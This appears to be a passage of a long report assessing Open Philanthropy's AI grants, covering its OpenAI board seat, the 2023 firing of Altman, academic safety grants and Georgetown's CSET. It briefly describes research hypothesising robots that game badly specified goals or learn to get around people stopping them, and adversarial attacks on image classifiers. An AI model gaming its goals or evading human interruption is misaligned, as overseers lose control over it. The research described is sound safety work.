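The timing also made the grant more useful than its size suggests. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total expenses were around $32 million. The grant could have covered nearly a year at that rate. Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter, twice Open Philanthropy's average, but he stopped during the founders' talks about OpenAI's future, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told a jury (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman testified that Musk's withdrawal had "put the company in a very difficult place". If so, Open Philanthropy's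 payments were probably among the largest that OpenAI could still rely on in 2018.

### Karnofsky on the board

Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, pieced together from tax filings and old copies of OpenAI's website, is the best record of the board's membership. Karnofsky was one of six directors at the end of 2017. After Musk left in February 2018, the board seems to have consisted of Karnofsky and three OpenAI founders (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever). New directors soon joined, including Reid Hoffman, who founded LinkedIn, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. By the end of 2020, Karnofsky had one of the board's eight votes.

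Very little is public about how Karnofsky used his board seat. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to think about them. He added that it is hard to establish what any one board member changed, and that he was unsure what the law allowed him to share. Others have said that the seat led to improvements that confidentiality agreements prevent anyone from describing. This may be true, but outsiders can't give the grant much credit for undisclosed results.

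OpenAI made at least two important decisions about its governance during these years. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. In 2019, OpenAI created a business that could take investors' money, but it capped their returns and left the nonprofit board in control. Karnofsky may have had these decisions in mind when he said in his interview that OpenAI had set "some important precedents", but he did not say which precedents he meant or what part he had played in them.

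Karnofsky's seat on the board may have given him only a limited view of OpenAI. The company used to have departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. When someone raised the subject with him in 2022, after he had served about four years as a director, he reportedly said that he had not signed one and did not know whether OpenAI used them.

Karnofsky left the board in the autumn of 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy before moving to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had joined the board that September. Loeber infers, plausibly, that Karnofsky picked her to replace him. But a reader of Loeber's essay pointed out that the agreement about the seat had lasted only three years, so by 2021 Open Philanthropy could recommend a successor but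 not insist on one.

### Five days in November 2023

Three directors left in the first seven months of 2023, leaving six. The remaining directors could not agree on replacements, according to a New York Times report. On 17 November Toner, D'Angelo, Sutskever and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board.

The directors' main complaint was that they could not trust what Altman told them. In a May 2024 interview that Hetzner (2024) reported for Fortune, Toner accused him of repeated dishonesty. She said the board learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Sutskever had been thinking about his own concerns for around a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. McCauley later testified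 to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the business (Piedmont Exedra).

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He returned as chief executive, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

The vote to remove Altman was the only time the board seat that Open Philanthropy had paid for clearly mattered. It passed with four of six votes, a bare majority, so an ally of Altman in Toner's seat could have blocked it. If the seat had been empty, the other three would still have outvoted Altman and Brockman. The grant's influence on the crisis therefore depends on who would have joined the board in 2021 if OpenAI had never had a director from Open Philanthropy, which nobody knows.

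The board seat can be defended despite Altman's return, because the outcome was uncertain at the time and forecasters thought he might well stay away. A director who tries to remove an executive for misleading the board is also doing what a safety-minded donor would want. But the attempt ended with two of the directors most concerned about AI safety off the board and Altman more secure than before. The four directors had the legal authority to dismiss him but apparently no plan for keeping the staff. Open Philanthropy's strategy had the same weakness, since it bought a share of the formal power in an organisation where employees and investors held most of the real power.

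### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the nonprofit into a minority shareholder that mostly gave away money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, resisted. Under the plan that OpenAI completed in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the right to appoint and dismiss the company's directors and received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Its safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model. In return, the public lost the valuable prospect of the nonprofit owning any AGI, which the 2019 arrangement had implied. The company may now sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. By December 2026 the nonprofit was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity,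 With $167 Billion* (2026).

The attorneys general deserve most of the credit for these terms. They could insist on the terms partly because the nonprofit had kept legal control in 2019, when Karnofsky was a director. If he fought for that control, it may be the best thing the grant achieved. He may not have needed to, because the law already required a charity to use its assets for its stated purpose.

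Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He asked for $150 billion for a charitable trust and for the court to undo the restructuring. In May 2026, an advisory jury took two hours to find against him, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury found he had missed the three-year deadline for filing his complaint and did not rule on its merits. His lawyer left open the possibility of an appeal.

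The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and whether early donors could have held it to its founding promises if they had sued sooner. The trial did put a good deal of testimony about OpenAI's early years on the public record. OpenAI argued that it had never promised Musk to remain a nonprofit forever, which should worry anyone who gave money because of what the founders said in 2015.

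### Did the money speed up a dangerous race?

The argument that the grant did serious harm has four steps:

1. The money allowed OpenAI to do research that it would otherwise have done later or not at all.
2. That research brought forward the systems that made OpenAI successful.
3. OpenAI's success made its rivals hurry.
4. Hurrying leaves less time to make AI safe.

Karnofsky accepts the last step, other things being equal. The third step is also fairly well supported, since ChatGPT's popularity pushed Google and others to release competing products quickly. The first two steps have much weaker support.

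One of Moskovitz's critics supported their argument by comparing AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. With the $103 million from other donors, OpenAI would have had about a 65% chance of at least one breakthrough. Open Philanthropy's $30 million would have raised this to about 74%. The 1% is invented, but the example shows that a donor can matter even when nobody can point to the experiment their money paid for. An early breakthrough could also attract the next investor.

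Moskovitz thought this made fundraising look more dependent on luck than it was. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, an AI laboratory with almost no products, and watched it raise money repeatedly. Its investors needed an exciting story and some smaller successes, and OpenAI had famous founders and excellent researchers. The urn model also makes the grant look less important after 2019, because Microsoft's $1 billion pays for a thousand more draws and makes a breakthrough almost certain with or without Open Philanthropy.

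So any harm from the grant would mostly come from speeding up OpenAI's work. If OpenAI would otherwise have run short of money in 2018 and cut back its research, the grant might have brought its later successes forward by several months. Speeding up the whole industry by a few months would be a serious harm. But this hardly supports the much larger charge that Open Philanthropy created the race, because DeepMind was already trying to build AGI, Google had far more money than OpenAI, and OpenAI had existed for more than a year before the grant.

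### Would someone else have paid?

Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without Open Philanthropy at "effectively 0%". After rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised money and set up its business sooner. Alternatively, he thought, its first donors might have given more. He remembered Altman's attitude as relaxed, closer to inviting a friend to join than to selling a seat because he needed cash.

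The point about OpenAI's existence is plainly right. The claim that other donors would have replaced the grant is less certain. Moskovitz pointed out that the founding donors had committed up to $1 billion, but all the nonprofit's donors together gave only 13% of that, and Musk was already leaving. Moskovitz is also defending a grant made with his own money, and he later invested in a competitor of OpenAI.

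The stronger evidence is that OpenAI's leaders were already considering investors. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that they considered setting up a for-profit subsidiary in 2017 and discussed giving Musk a majority stake. Savitt told the jury that by then Musk wanted to own more than half of a for-profit company and to merge OpenAI with Tesla. If donations had stopped, OpenAI could have sold shares to another investor in 2018, though probably on worse terms because it had fewer results to show.

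If so, the grant may have kept OpenAI a nonprofit for longer and delayed much larger investments by putting off the search for investors. Moskovitz hoped that the grant had slowed things down for this reason. It might have, but the delay also gave OpenAI time to produce better results and then bargain with Microsoft from a stronger position. Because these effects oppose each other, the net result was most likely a speedup or a delay of a few months at most, with no strong reason to expect one over the other.

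### Did the influence justify the price?

Even if Open Philanthropy misjudged the effect of its money, the grant could still have been a good one. This would be true only if Karnofsky changed some of OpenAI's decisions, the changes lasted, and their value exceeded any downsides of the funding and the association.

Karnofsky's general defence of OpenAI covers only part of this. He said that OpenAI had done some good things and was probably much more interested in the risks than the company that would have taken its place. He called the question "highly debatable" and distinguished OpenAI's record from the grant's. That distinction is fair, but it also means that OpenAI's good decisions count in the grant's favour only if Open Philanthropy helped bring them about.

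In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on alignment over the next four years, and some of the grant's defenders thought this was such a decision. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because the computing power that companies use for training had been growing roughly fourfold every year. At that pace, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of what OpenAI used in 2027. Karnofsky had also left the board nearly two years earlier. The team that was supposed to use the computing power broke up in May 2024, when its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned.

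A safety director's main value might have been preventing a bad decision the public never heard about, so the lack of known successes doesn't prove there were none. One defender argued that the grant was an excellent trade if it made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. Over ten years, 0.001% is less than an hour, and the same person thought the real speed-up was far larger. Nobody has measured the 5% either, so both numbers are close to guesses, and the trade could be excellent or terrible depending on their true values.

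Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, returned in September 2026, when the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed him to its board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the next three years at about 15%. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level, but he thought that OpenAI could significantly reduce it if it "rises to the occasion". The reasoning behind the 2017 grant was similar. No donor bought Christiano his seat, which suggests that an expert can sometimes gain this kind of influence without a $30 million grant.

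Judging by the public evidence, the board seat gave Open Philanthropy access it could not have had otherwise but produced few lasting results. The three-year limit was a serious flaw, because a donor who expected OpenAI to become dangerous as it succeeded should have wanted influence more in 2023 than in 2018. Open Philanthropy had a formal claim to influence only while OpenAI was small.

### The value of an endorsement

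Some of the grant's harshest critics worry more about the message it sent than about the money. Benjamin Hoffman made this argument within weeks of the announcement. The $30 million grant was 3% of the $1 billion that people thought OpenAI had, but more than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have given up the board seat for something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. If OpenAI did need the money, he argued, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand a lab whose work increased the danger from AI.

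Readers of his essay suggested other explanations. OpenAI might have wanted Karnofsky's advice and used the donation to explain why other organisations could not have board seats too. One reader doubted that OpenAI needed a charity's approval, since it had famous founders and was already hiring the people it wanted. Another noted that OpenAI had pledges rather than cash, which turned out to be correct.

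Hoffman judged OpenAI's motives too quickly, but his prediction about how people would interpret the grant was sensible. He thought that a year later, someone deciding where to work or give would see the grant on Open Philanthropy's list and assume that the experts had approved OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's opinion carried unusual weight because it also funded many of the people who might have criticised the laboratory. At least some of them probably hesitated to attack its partner, though how many is unknown. OpenAI would have gained most of its public standing from its own results and from Musk's name.

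### Did it draw safety researchers to OpenAI?

OpenAI's best-known safety researchers, Amodei and Christiano, were already there when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so it did not bring them in. Those who joined later had many reasons besides Open Philanthropy's approval, such as pay and computing power. The grant may have removed a doubt for some of them, since the field's largest funder was now an official partner.

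The researchers at OpenAI who worried about AI's long-term dangers could matter more than the $30 million. One supporter of the grant guessed that their work there had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. He still thought their presence was probably good overall, because of their safety work and their influence inside the company. He also thought most of them would have gone there without the grant.

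If his guess is roughly right, even a small share of responsibility would be the grant's largest effect. If the researchers sped up AI by eighteen months and a tenth of them came because of Open Philanthropy, its share would be nearly two months. That is comparable to any plausible effect of the money itself, and Open Philanthropy would also share credit for the researchers' safety work. Both figures are speculative, but critics who look only at the budget are probably missing the grant's main effect.

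### The link to Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and had started Anthropic by 2021. It became one of OpenAI's main rivals. A New York Times report quoted by Willison says that a senior scientist and other researchers left after failing to persuade OpenAI's board to push Altman out. The newspaper cited three people familiar with the attempt.

If the report is accurate, a group that included Karnofsky's brother-in-law brought the complaint to a board on which Karnofsky sat. Nobody has said publicly whether he supported them, recused himself or thought they were wrong. The episode is some evidence against the idea that the seat gave Open Philanthropy much power, because the board kept Altman despite a complaint from the people Open Philanthropy trusted most. It also means some of the doubts about Altman that surfaced in 2023 were at least two years old.

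The grant was probably not a major cause of Anthropic's founding. Dario Amodei had joined OpenAI before the grant, and his disagreements with Altman did not depend on it. Some critics argue that the connection helped Dario and his sister Daniela reach senior positions, which later impressed investors. They offer no direct evidence, and Dario's research is enough to explain his own promotion. The wider circle of donors mattered more once Anthropic existed. Moskovitz and Tallinn were among its first investors, according to an Astral Codex Ten passage reproduced on the wiki page *Dustin Moskowitz*.

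Even if Open Philanthropy deserved some credit for Anthropic's existence, that would not settle whether the grant was worthwhile. A second laboratory run by people worried about AI might pressure others to adopt better safety practices, or it might add another fast competitor. Karnofsky takes the hopeful view, and he joined Anthropic in January 2025. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), he argued that such a company can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, test policies that governments might later require, and learn what advanced AI can do. He made much the same bet on OpenAI in 2017, but he now works for Anthropic and his family owns shares in it. His view on whether it helps to work inside these companies deserves attention, but he is no longer a neutral funder.

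### What would settle the argument

OpenAI's monthly cash balance from 2017 to 2019 would be the best test of the claim about the race. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects the nonprofit's annual tax filings, but yearly totals cannot show whether the laboratory was six months or two years from running out of money. If it had plenty of cash, or a written offer from an investor, the money from the grant barely mattered. If it had postponed experiments or hiring until Open Philanthropy paid, critics would have a much stronger case.

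The board's minutes would be the best evidence of Karnofsky's influence. They could show whether he shaped the charter or changed the terms of the 2019 restructuring, and what he did when Amodei's group complained about Altman. Open Philanthropy's annual reviews would also help, especially if they recorded at the time what he thought he was achieving. Confidentiality agreements may cover some of this material, but OpenAI could waive them, and the Musk trial has already made public several matters the company would have preferred to keep private.

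The endorsement left fewer records. A survey could ask safety researchers who joined OpenAI between 2017 and 2021 what they would have done if Open Philanthropy had refused to work with it. But their memories would be unreliable by now, particularly those of people who became rich there or resigned in protest.

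## Direct grants to machine learning academics, 2017 to 2020

In March 2017, the same month as its OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy gave Percy Liang of Stanford $25,000 to plan research on AI safety. By the end of 2019 it had made five much larger grants, totaling about $7.4 million, to professors at Stanford, Montreal and Berkeley. From 2018 it also supported doctoral students, spending about $5.9 million on the first three classes. Together, these grants came to less than half of what OpenAI received.

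### Why Open Philanthropy paid professors

Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) gives three aims for these grants: to bring in younger researchers, make progress on technical problems and establish AI safety as a field. Doctoral students mostly work on what their supervisors work on, and they need a subject that will impress the people who hire professors. If well-known laboratories published on safety, students could write theses on it without risking their careers, and some would later supervise students of their own.

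| Recipient | Awarded | Amount | Length | Planned subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang, Stanford | May 2017 | $1,337,600 | Four years | Resisting attacks, checking that systems work as designed, knowing when they are unsure, and giving them goals in ordinary language |
| Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, Montreal | July 2017 | $2,400,000 | Four years | Left largely open |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | 2017 | $1,450,016 | Four years | Robots with badly specified goals |
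| Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, Berkeley | November 2018 | $1,145,000 | Three years | Making systems more robust and easier to interpret |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | December 2019 | $1,111,000 | Three years | Robustness, learning people's values and combining their preferences |

Much of the money was for students. Liang, Levine and Dragan each planned to spend only about a fifth of their time on the funded work, with three students at Stanford and four at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy let the professors change direction, even though it disagreed with some of their plans. Liang had once persuaded Dewey that a line of research was useful after Dewey had doubted it.

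Several recipients already worked on safety. Liang had won one of FLI's 2015 awards, Abbeel and Dragan belonged to Russell's centre, and Steinhardt had advised Open Philanthropy on its review of MIRI. Bengio and Levine were closer to the newcomers that the strategy needed.

### Montreal

Bengio was one of the most respected researchers in deep learning, and Open Philanthropy believed that many of the field's most talented people passed through his laboratory before taking other jobs. But Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) acknowledges that the institute was already fairly well funded. A well-funded laboratory may spend a grant on research it would otherwise have paid for from another budget. Bengio said that he could productively use another $400,000 a year for safety research, and Open Philanthropy gave him that amount. Joelle Pineau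 and Doina Precup, at nearby McGill University, shared $200,000 a year.

One McGill paper that thanks Open Philanthropy, *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018), describes a program that learns to avoid risky situations. The program learns by predicting how much reward its choices will bring and correcting its predictions. The method penalises choices whose results keep differing from the predictions. In one test, the program had to cross four rooms to reach a goal worth 50 points. Ordinary squares were worth nothing, and icy squares gave a random score from −15 to 15 points, averaging zero. A program trained only to maximise its average score would have no reason to avoid the ice, but this one learned to go around it. It also beat the unmodified version at three Atari games.

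This could help a delivery robot, but it has little relevance to the dangers of advanced AI. The method penalises surprise, so it would not penalise an AI for harm that the AI caused reliably.

Open Philanthropy planned to decide in 2020 whether to renew the grant, and expected to stop if Bengio had spent half or more of the money on research it did not find promising. Its later grants to the institute, now called Mila, include $237,931 for a study of AI consciousness and $2 million over two years for safety research.

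### A guarantee against altered images

Liang's students worked on a well-known weakness of image-recognition programs, which can fail when an image is changed too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers kept proposing defences that others then broke. One defence lasted five days, and a single team broke seven that a leading conference published in 2018.

Liang's group wanted to end this contest with a certificate, a proof that no change below a certain size can fool the program on a particular image. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) did this for small networks that read handwritten digits. It guaranteed that no attack could push the error rate above 35% if each pixel changed by at most a tenth of the range from black to white. Later that year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, by the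 same three researchers, extended the idea to deeper networks and gave much tighter guarantees.

The network gives every digit a score and picks the highest. Suppose an image shows a 3, and an attacker wants the network to read it as an 8. The researchers look for the largest possible value of the score for 8 minus the score for 3, across all permitted changes to the image. If that value is below zero, the attack must fail. If the same is true for the other eight wrong digits, no permitted change can make the network misread the image.

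Finding that largest value exactly is very slow for all but tiny networks. Each unit in the network adds up its inputs to get a number *x* and outputs *z*, which equals *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. This sudden change at zero makes the search hard. Raghunathan and her colleagues replaced the rule with three conditions that mean the same thing:

- *z* ≥ 0
- *z* ≥ *x*
- *z*(*z* − *x*) = 0

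The last condition means *z* must be either 0 or *x*, and the other two make it the larger of these. If *x* is 3, *z* must be 0 or 3 and also at least 3, so it is 3. If *x* is −2, *z* must be 0 or −2 and also at least 0, so it is 0.

The conditions still contain products such as *z* times *x*, which keep the problem hard. The method therefore replaces each quantity with a vector (a list of numbers) and each product of two quantities with the dot product of their vectors. This version can be solved with standard software. It allows everything the real network can do and some things the network can't, so the answer may be too high but never too low. If the answer is below zero, the image is certainly safe.

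An older method, based on linear programming, limits each unit separately. Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1. One unit outputs *a* + *b* when that is positive, and another outputs *a* − *b* when that is positive. The two outputs can never add up to more than 2, because raising *b* increases *a* + *b* but decreases *a* − *b*. The linear method allows a total of 3, because it doesn't account for the units sharing inputs. The vector method accounts for how the units are related and allows at most about 2.83. In a random network with *n* inputs and *n* units, the linear limit grows in proportion to *n*², and the vector limit grows no faster than *n*<sup>1.5</sup>.

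The researchers tried both methods on three networks, using the same 1,000 images. A strong attack gives a lower bound on the maximum error an attacker can cause, and a certificate gives an upper bound.

| How the network was trained | Error under a strong attack | Most error possible, vector method | Most error possible, linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| To satisfy a linear certificate | 18% | 20% | 22% |
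| To satisfy the group's first certificate | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| Only to withstand attacks | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The last row matters most because the network in it was not trained to be certifiable. Its true worst-case error is between 9% and 18%, but the linear method could not rule out an error of 100%.

The method was slow. Each image took about 25 minutes, so 1,000 of them would take one four-core computer 17 days. The largest of these networks had only 500 hidden units. Raghunathan and her colleagues also acknowledged that many real attackers make changes anyone can see, or reword a sentence without altering its meaning. Nobody had a good mathematical description of such changes.

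Open Philanthropy also gave $100,000 to Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr, also at Stanford, for research on the security of machine learning. It said that studying worst-case performance was a promising way to make sure that models are "doing the right thing" in general. This is reasonable, since an advanced AI might behave well in a million tests and then fail disastrously in an unusual situation. But a certificate needs an exact definition of a wrong answer, and nobody knows how to define a harmful plan as exactly as a misread handwritten digit.

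The field would also have had such guarantees without Open Philanthropy. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong independently developed similar guarantees in 2017, and two other researchers used a different method to certify a network of moderate size in 2018. FLI can also claim credit for the second Stanford paper, because its award helped pay for it.

Two later papers that acknowledge Open Philanthropy were mostly about ordinary reliability. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that systems that do well on familiar data also tend to do well on somewhat different data. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) is about combining systems so that improving results on one kind of data doesn't worsen them on the other. Open Philanthropy was satisfied enough to give Liang another $1.5 million over three years. Longterm Wiki dates that grant to November 2021.

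### Robots at Berkeley

The Berkeley proposal had the most direct connection to advanced AI. In *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, Levine and Dragan wanted to see whether real robots would show milder forms of the problems that theorists expected from a superintelligent agent. They argued that the number of ways to misinterpret a simple goal grows exponentially as a robot's surroundings become more complicated, so experiments in very simple settings would miss most of the problems.

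They planned to give robots goals that invited misbehaviour. For example, a robot told to deliver a container of liquid might pour the liquid out first, because an empty container is easier to carry. They also planned to have people stop a robot mid-task or guide it by hand, to see whether it learned to get around them. This would have physically tested the worry behind "The Off-Switch Game", a paper Dragan had co-written. Robots can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. In one of Levine's earlier experiments, a robot that taught itself to pick things up came to overwhelmingly prefer rubber erasers, because it had found early on how to grasp them.

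It is unclear how much of this plan they carried out, but Open Philanthropy kept supporting Dragan and gave her laboratory $775,000 in February 2025.

Steinhardt's grant also covered subjects close to alignment, such as learning what people value. The grant to Abbeel and Tamar, described in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* (2018), was more conventional. It paid students to study whether generative models, which learn to produce data like their training data, could make other systems more robust and easier to understand.

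### The doctoral fellows

Open Philanthropy chose its first seven fellows in 2018 from more than 180 applicants. It wanted students who would make the long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research, but it left them free to decide what that meant. It chose eight more in 2019. About nine of the fifteen had some connection to safety, going by the interests listed when they joined.

| Main interest on joining | 2018 class | 2019 class |
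|---|---|---|
| Reliable or robust systems | Aditi Raghunathan, Felix Berkenkamp | Andrew Ilyas, Julius Adebayo, Lydia Liu |
| Understanding how systems work inside | Ruth Fong | Pratyusha Kalluri |
| Systems that serve or work with people | | Smitha Milli, Siddharth Karamcheti |
| Other machine learning | Chris Maddison, Jon Gauthier, Michael Janner, Noam Brown | Aidan Gomez, Max Simchowitz |

Only Milli, also a CHAI student, was described as working on systems that are "more value-aligned". At the other extreme, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) describes Gomez as looking for ways to scale single networks toward trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them. Open Philanthropy chose him knowing that this was capabilities research.

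The fellows' later careers vary just as much. Raghunathan became a professor at Carnegie Mellon and still works on reliability. Milli went to Meta. Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Brown joined OpenAI, where he helped build models that reason at length before they answer. At least two fellows have therefore done a good deal to make AI more powerful, but four careers are too few to judge the programme by, and it is unclear how many of the fifteen were working on safety in 2026.

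Most of the fellows would have got their doctorates anyway. Raghunathan had already published her first robustness certificate when she won her place. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) offered up to five years of support with a $40,000 annual stipend, and invited students who already had funding to apply if they liked the mission and the community. For such students, the main benefits were a community of people with similar interests and independence from a supervisor's grants.

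Encouragingly, more than 380 students applied in 2020, according to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* (2020). That was about twice as many as in either earlier year, though machine learning was also growing quickly. By 2022 Open Philanthropy had chosen 40 fellows at a cost of about $8.7 million, and FLI was paying half the cost of some fellowships.

### What changed Bengio's mind

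In 2023 Bengio began to warn publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and he quickly became one of the most prominent scientists to do so. Open Philanthropy had given his group $1.6 million for safety research in 2017, but the order of events doesn't show that the grant led to his warnings.

The dates don't support this very well, because Bengio had apparently become more sympathetic before the money arrived. In a LessWrong discussion of the award, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter recalled that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" three years earlier, and thought that FLI's 2017 conference had changed his mind. Another had heard a rumour that David Krueger, one of Bengio's students, was behind much of the work on safety. These are only comments on a forum, but before making the grant, Open Philanthropy also found that Bengio's views overlapped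 a good deal with its own.

Bengio was still not warning about AI in 2017. He has attributed his change of view in 2023 mainly to ChatGPT, which came out more than five years after the grant and convinced him that AI as capable as people could be much closer than he had thought. Geoffrey Hinton started giving similar warnings in the same few months, so progress in AI was probably enough to change the minds of people like them.

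The grant may still have had a small effect. It gave students in Bengio's laboratory a reason to work on safety, so he would have known the arguments well by the time he came to believe them. But he might have learned them from Krueger or Russell anyway.

### Kaplan's $55,000

In 2020, Open Philanthropy gave $55,000 to Johns Hopkins University, where Jared Kaplan was a physicist. Kaplan later co-founded Anthropic and is its chief science officer, according to the wiki page *Jared Kaplan*. At first glance, his later role makes the grant look like exceptionally good value.

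Open Philanthropy gave the money for early research by Kaplan and his colleague Brice Ménard on the principles behind the training and performance of neural networks. One result was a theory of why error falls so regularly as networks get larger. A network's loss, a measure of its error, often falls in proportion to *N*<sup>−α</sup>, where *N* is its number of parameters and α is a constant that depends on the task.

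Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that the scaling exponent α depends on *d*, the number of independent ways the data can vary. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but real photographs differ in far fewer ways. A network with *N* parameters in effect divides the space of possible data into about *N* regions, each about *N*<sup>−1/*d*</sup> wide, and fits a straight-line rule within each one. The rule's error grows with the square of the region's width, and the usual measures of loss square that error, so α is about 4/*d*. Doubling the network therefore halves the loss if *d* is 4, but cuts it by only 7% if *d* is 40.

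The theory worked well on artificial data and on a standard set of small photographs. For language models, α was about 0.076, which implied a *d* of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90. Their theory allows for this gap when a task splits into separate parts, though they admitted that an exact match would have been more exciting. Kaplan continued this work in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), whose acknowledgments also include Open Philanthropy.

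This research helps people forecast when dangerous systems might arrive and helps companies decide how much to spend on building them, but it does nothing directly to make AI safer. The more influential discovery, that language models improve predictably as they grow, came from an earlier paper that Kaplan wrote with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's future chief executive, and others. Because the two were already working together before the research from this grant appeared, the $55,000 grant deserves almost none of the credit or blame for Anthropic.

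### Would they have done the work anyway?

A sceptic could say that Open Philanthropy paid for research on robustness, calibration and interpretability that the same people would have done anyway. Academics are good at describing their existing work in whatever terms a funder prefers, and on this view the grants mainly led them to add the word "safety" to their introductions. Much of the evidence fits. Most of Liang's planned topics were already standard subjects in machine learning, Bengio's laboratory was not short of money or students, and Kolter and Wong independently developed a similar certificate.

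Open Philanthropy said it would consider the Montreal grant worthwhile even if Bengio pursued exactly the projects he had already proposed, because it cared at least as much about the students who would pass through as about the projects. Liang thought work on reliability would show how existing research relates to the risks from advanced AI, and so draw more and better researchers to work on those risks. He also thought the general principles were reasonably likely to carry over to advanced systems, but conceded that this would be much harder to evaluate.

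Levine and Dragan expected the habit of running careful safety experiments to outlast any particular finding, even if future AI looked nothing like their robots. That habit has lasted, and researchers now routinely put AI agents in realistic situations and watch for misbehaviour, but many other groups were also moving toward such experiments.

The sceptic is mostly right about the papers. Few of them dealt with problems that only advanced AI would have, and the rest dealt with problems that other people were also working on. The grants could still have been worthwhile if they changed what even a few talented students did for the rest of their careers. Stanford's grant paid for about three students at a time. A single student who went on to lead a good safety group, and who would otherwise have ignored the subject, might justify the whole grant. But a student who used the support to make AI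 more powerful could cancel out that benefit.

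## Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, from 2019

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy made its largest early AI grant, giving Georgetown University in Washington $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which would advise governments. Within about two years several of the centre's staff had moved to the White House, and in October 2022 the United States cut China off from the best AI chips. Few other grants in this history have as good a claim to have changed what a government did. It is much harder to say whether the change made a catastrophe less likely.

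### A bet on Jason Matheny

Open Philanthropy expected rapid progress in AI to lead to calls for government action, and thought the results would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. It therefore wanted officials to have good advisers.

Much of the case for the grant rested on the founding director, Jason Matheny. Open Philanthropy thought he combined standing in government with concern about dangerous technology "to a unique degree". After working at FHI, Matheny had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. According to Georgetown University, he had also co-chaired the group that wrote the government's 2016 plan for AI research. He sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Earlier, he had worked in global health for years.

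The funder published four doubts. It might be too early to give officials useful advice about advanced AI. CSET might draw attention to the subject and so lead to premature regulation. The centre depended heavily on Matheny, and new organisations usually run into unexpected problems.

Open Philanthropy gave a fifth worry as a reason for making the grant. It thought national security officials often cared too much about technological superiority. A country with the best technology can still suffer an accident or stumble into an arms race, and Open Philanthropy feared that the single-minded pursuit of superiority would make both more likely. It took this view from *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. It intended CSET to help correct officials' excessive focus on superiority.

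Matheny left after about two years to join the Biden administration, and in 2022 he became head of RAND, a much larger research organisation. Open Philanthropy had said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It gave another $8 million in January 2021, while he was still in charge. That August it added $38.92 million over three years, so it evidently decided the centre could manage without him. The three grants total $101.9 million. Matheny's successor, Dewey Murdick, told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant was "basically a risk" and the latest one a validation.

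### Money and leadership in 2026

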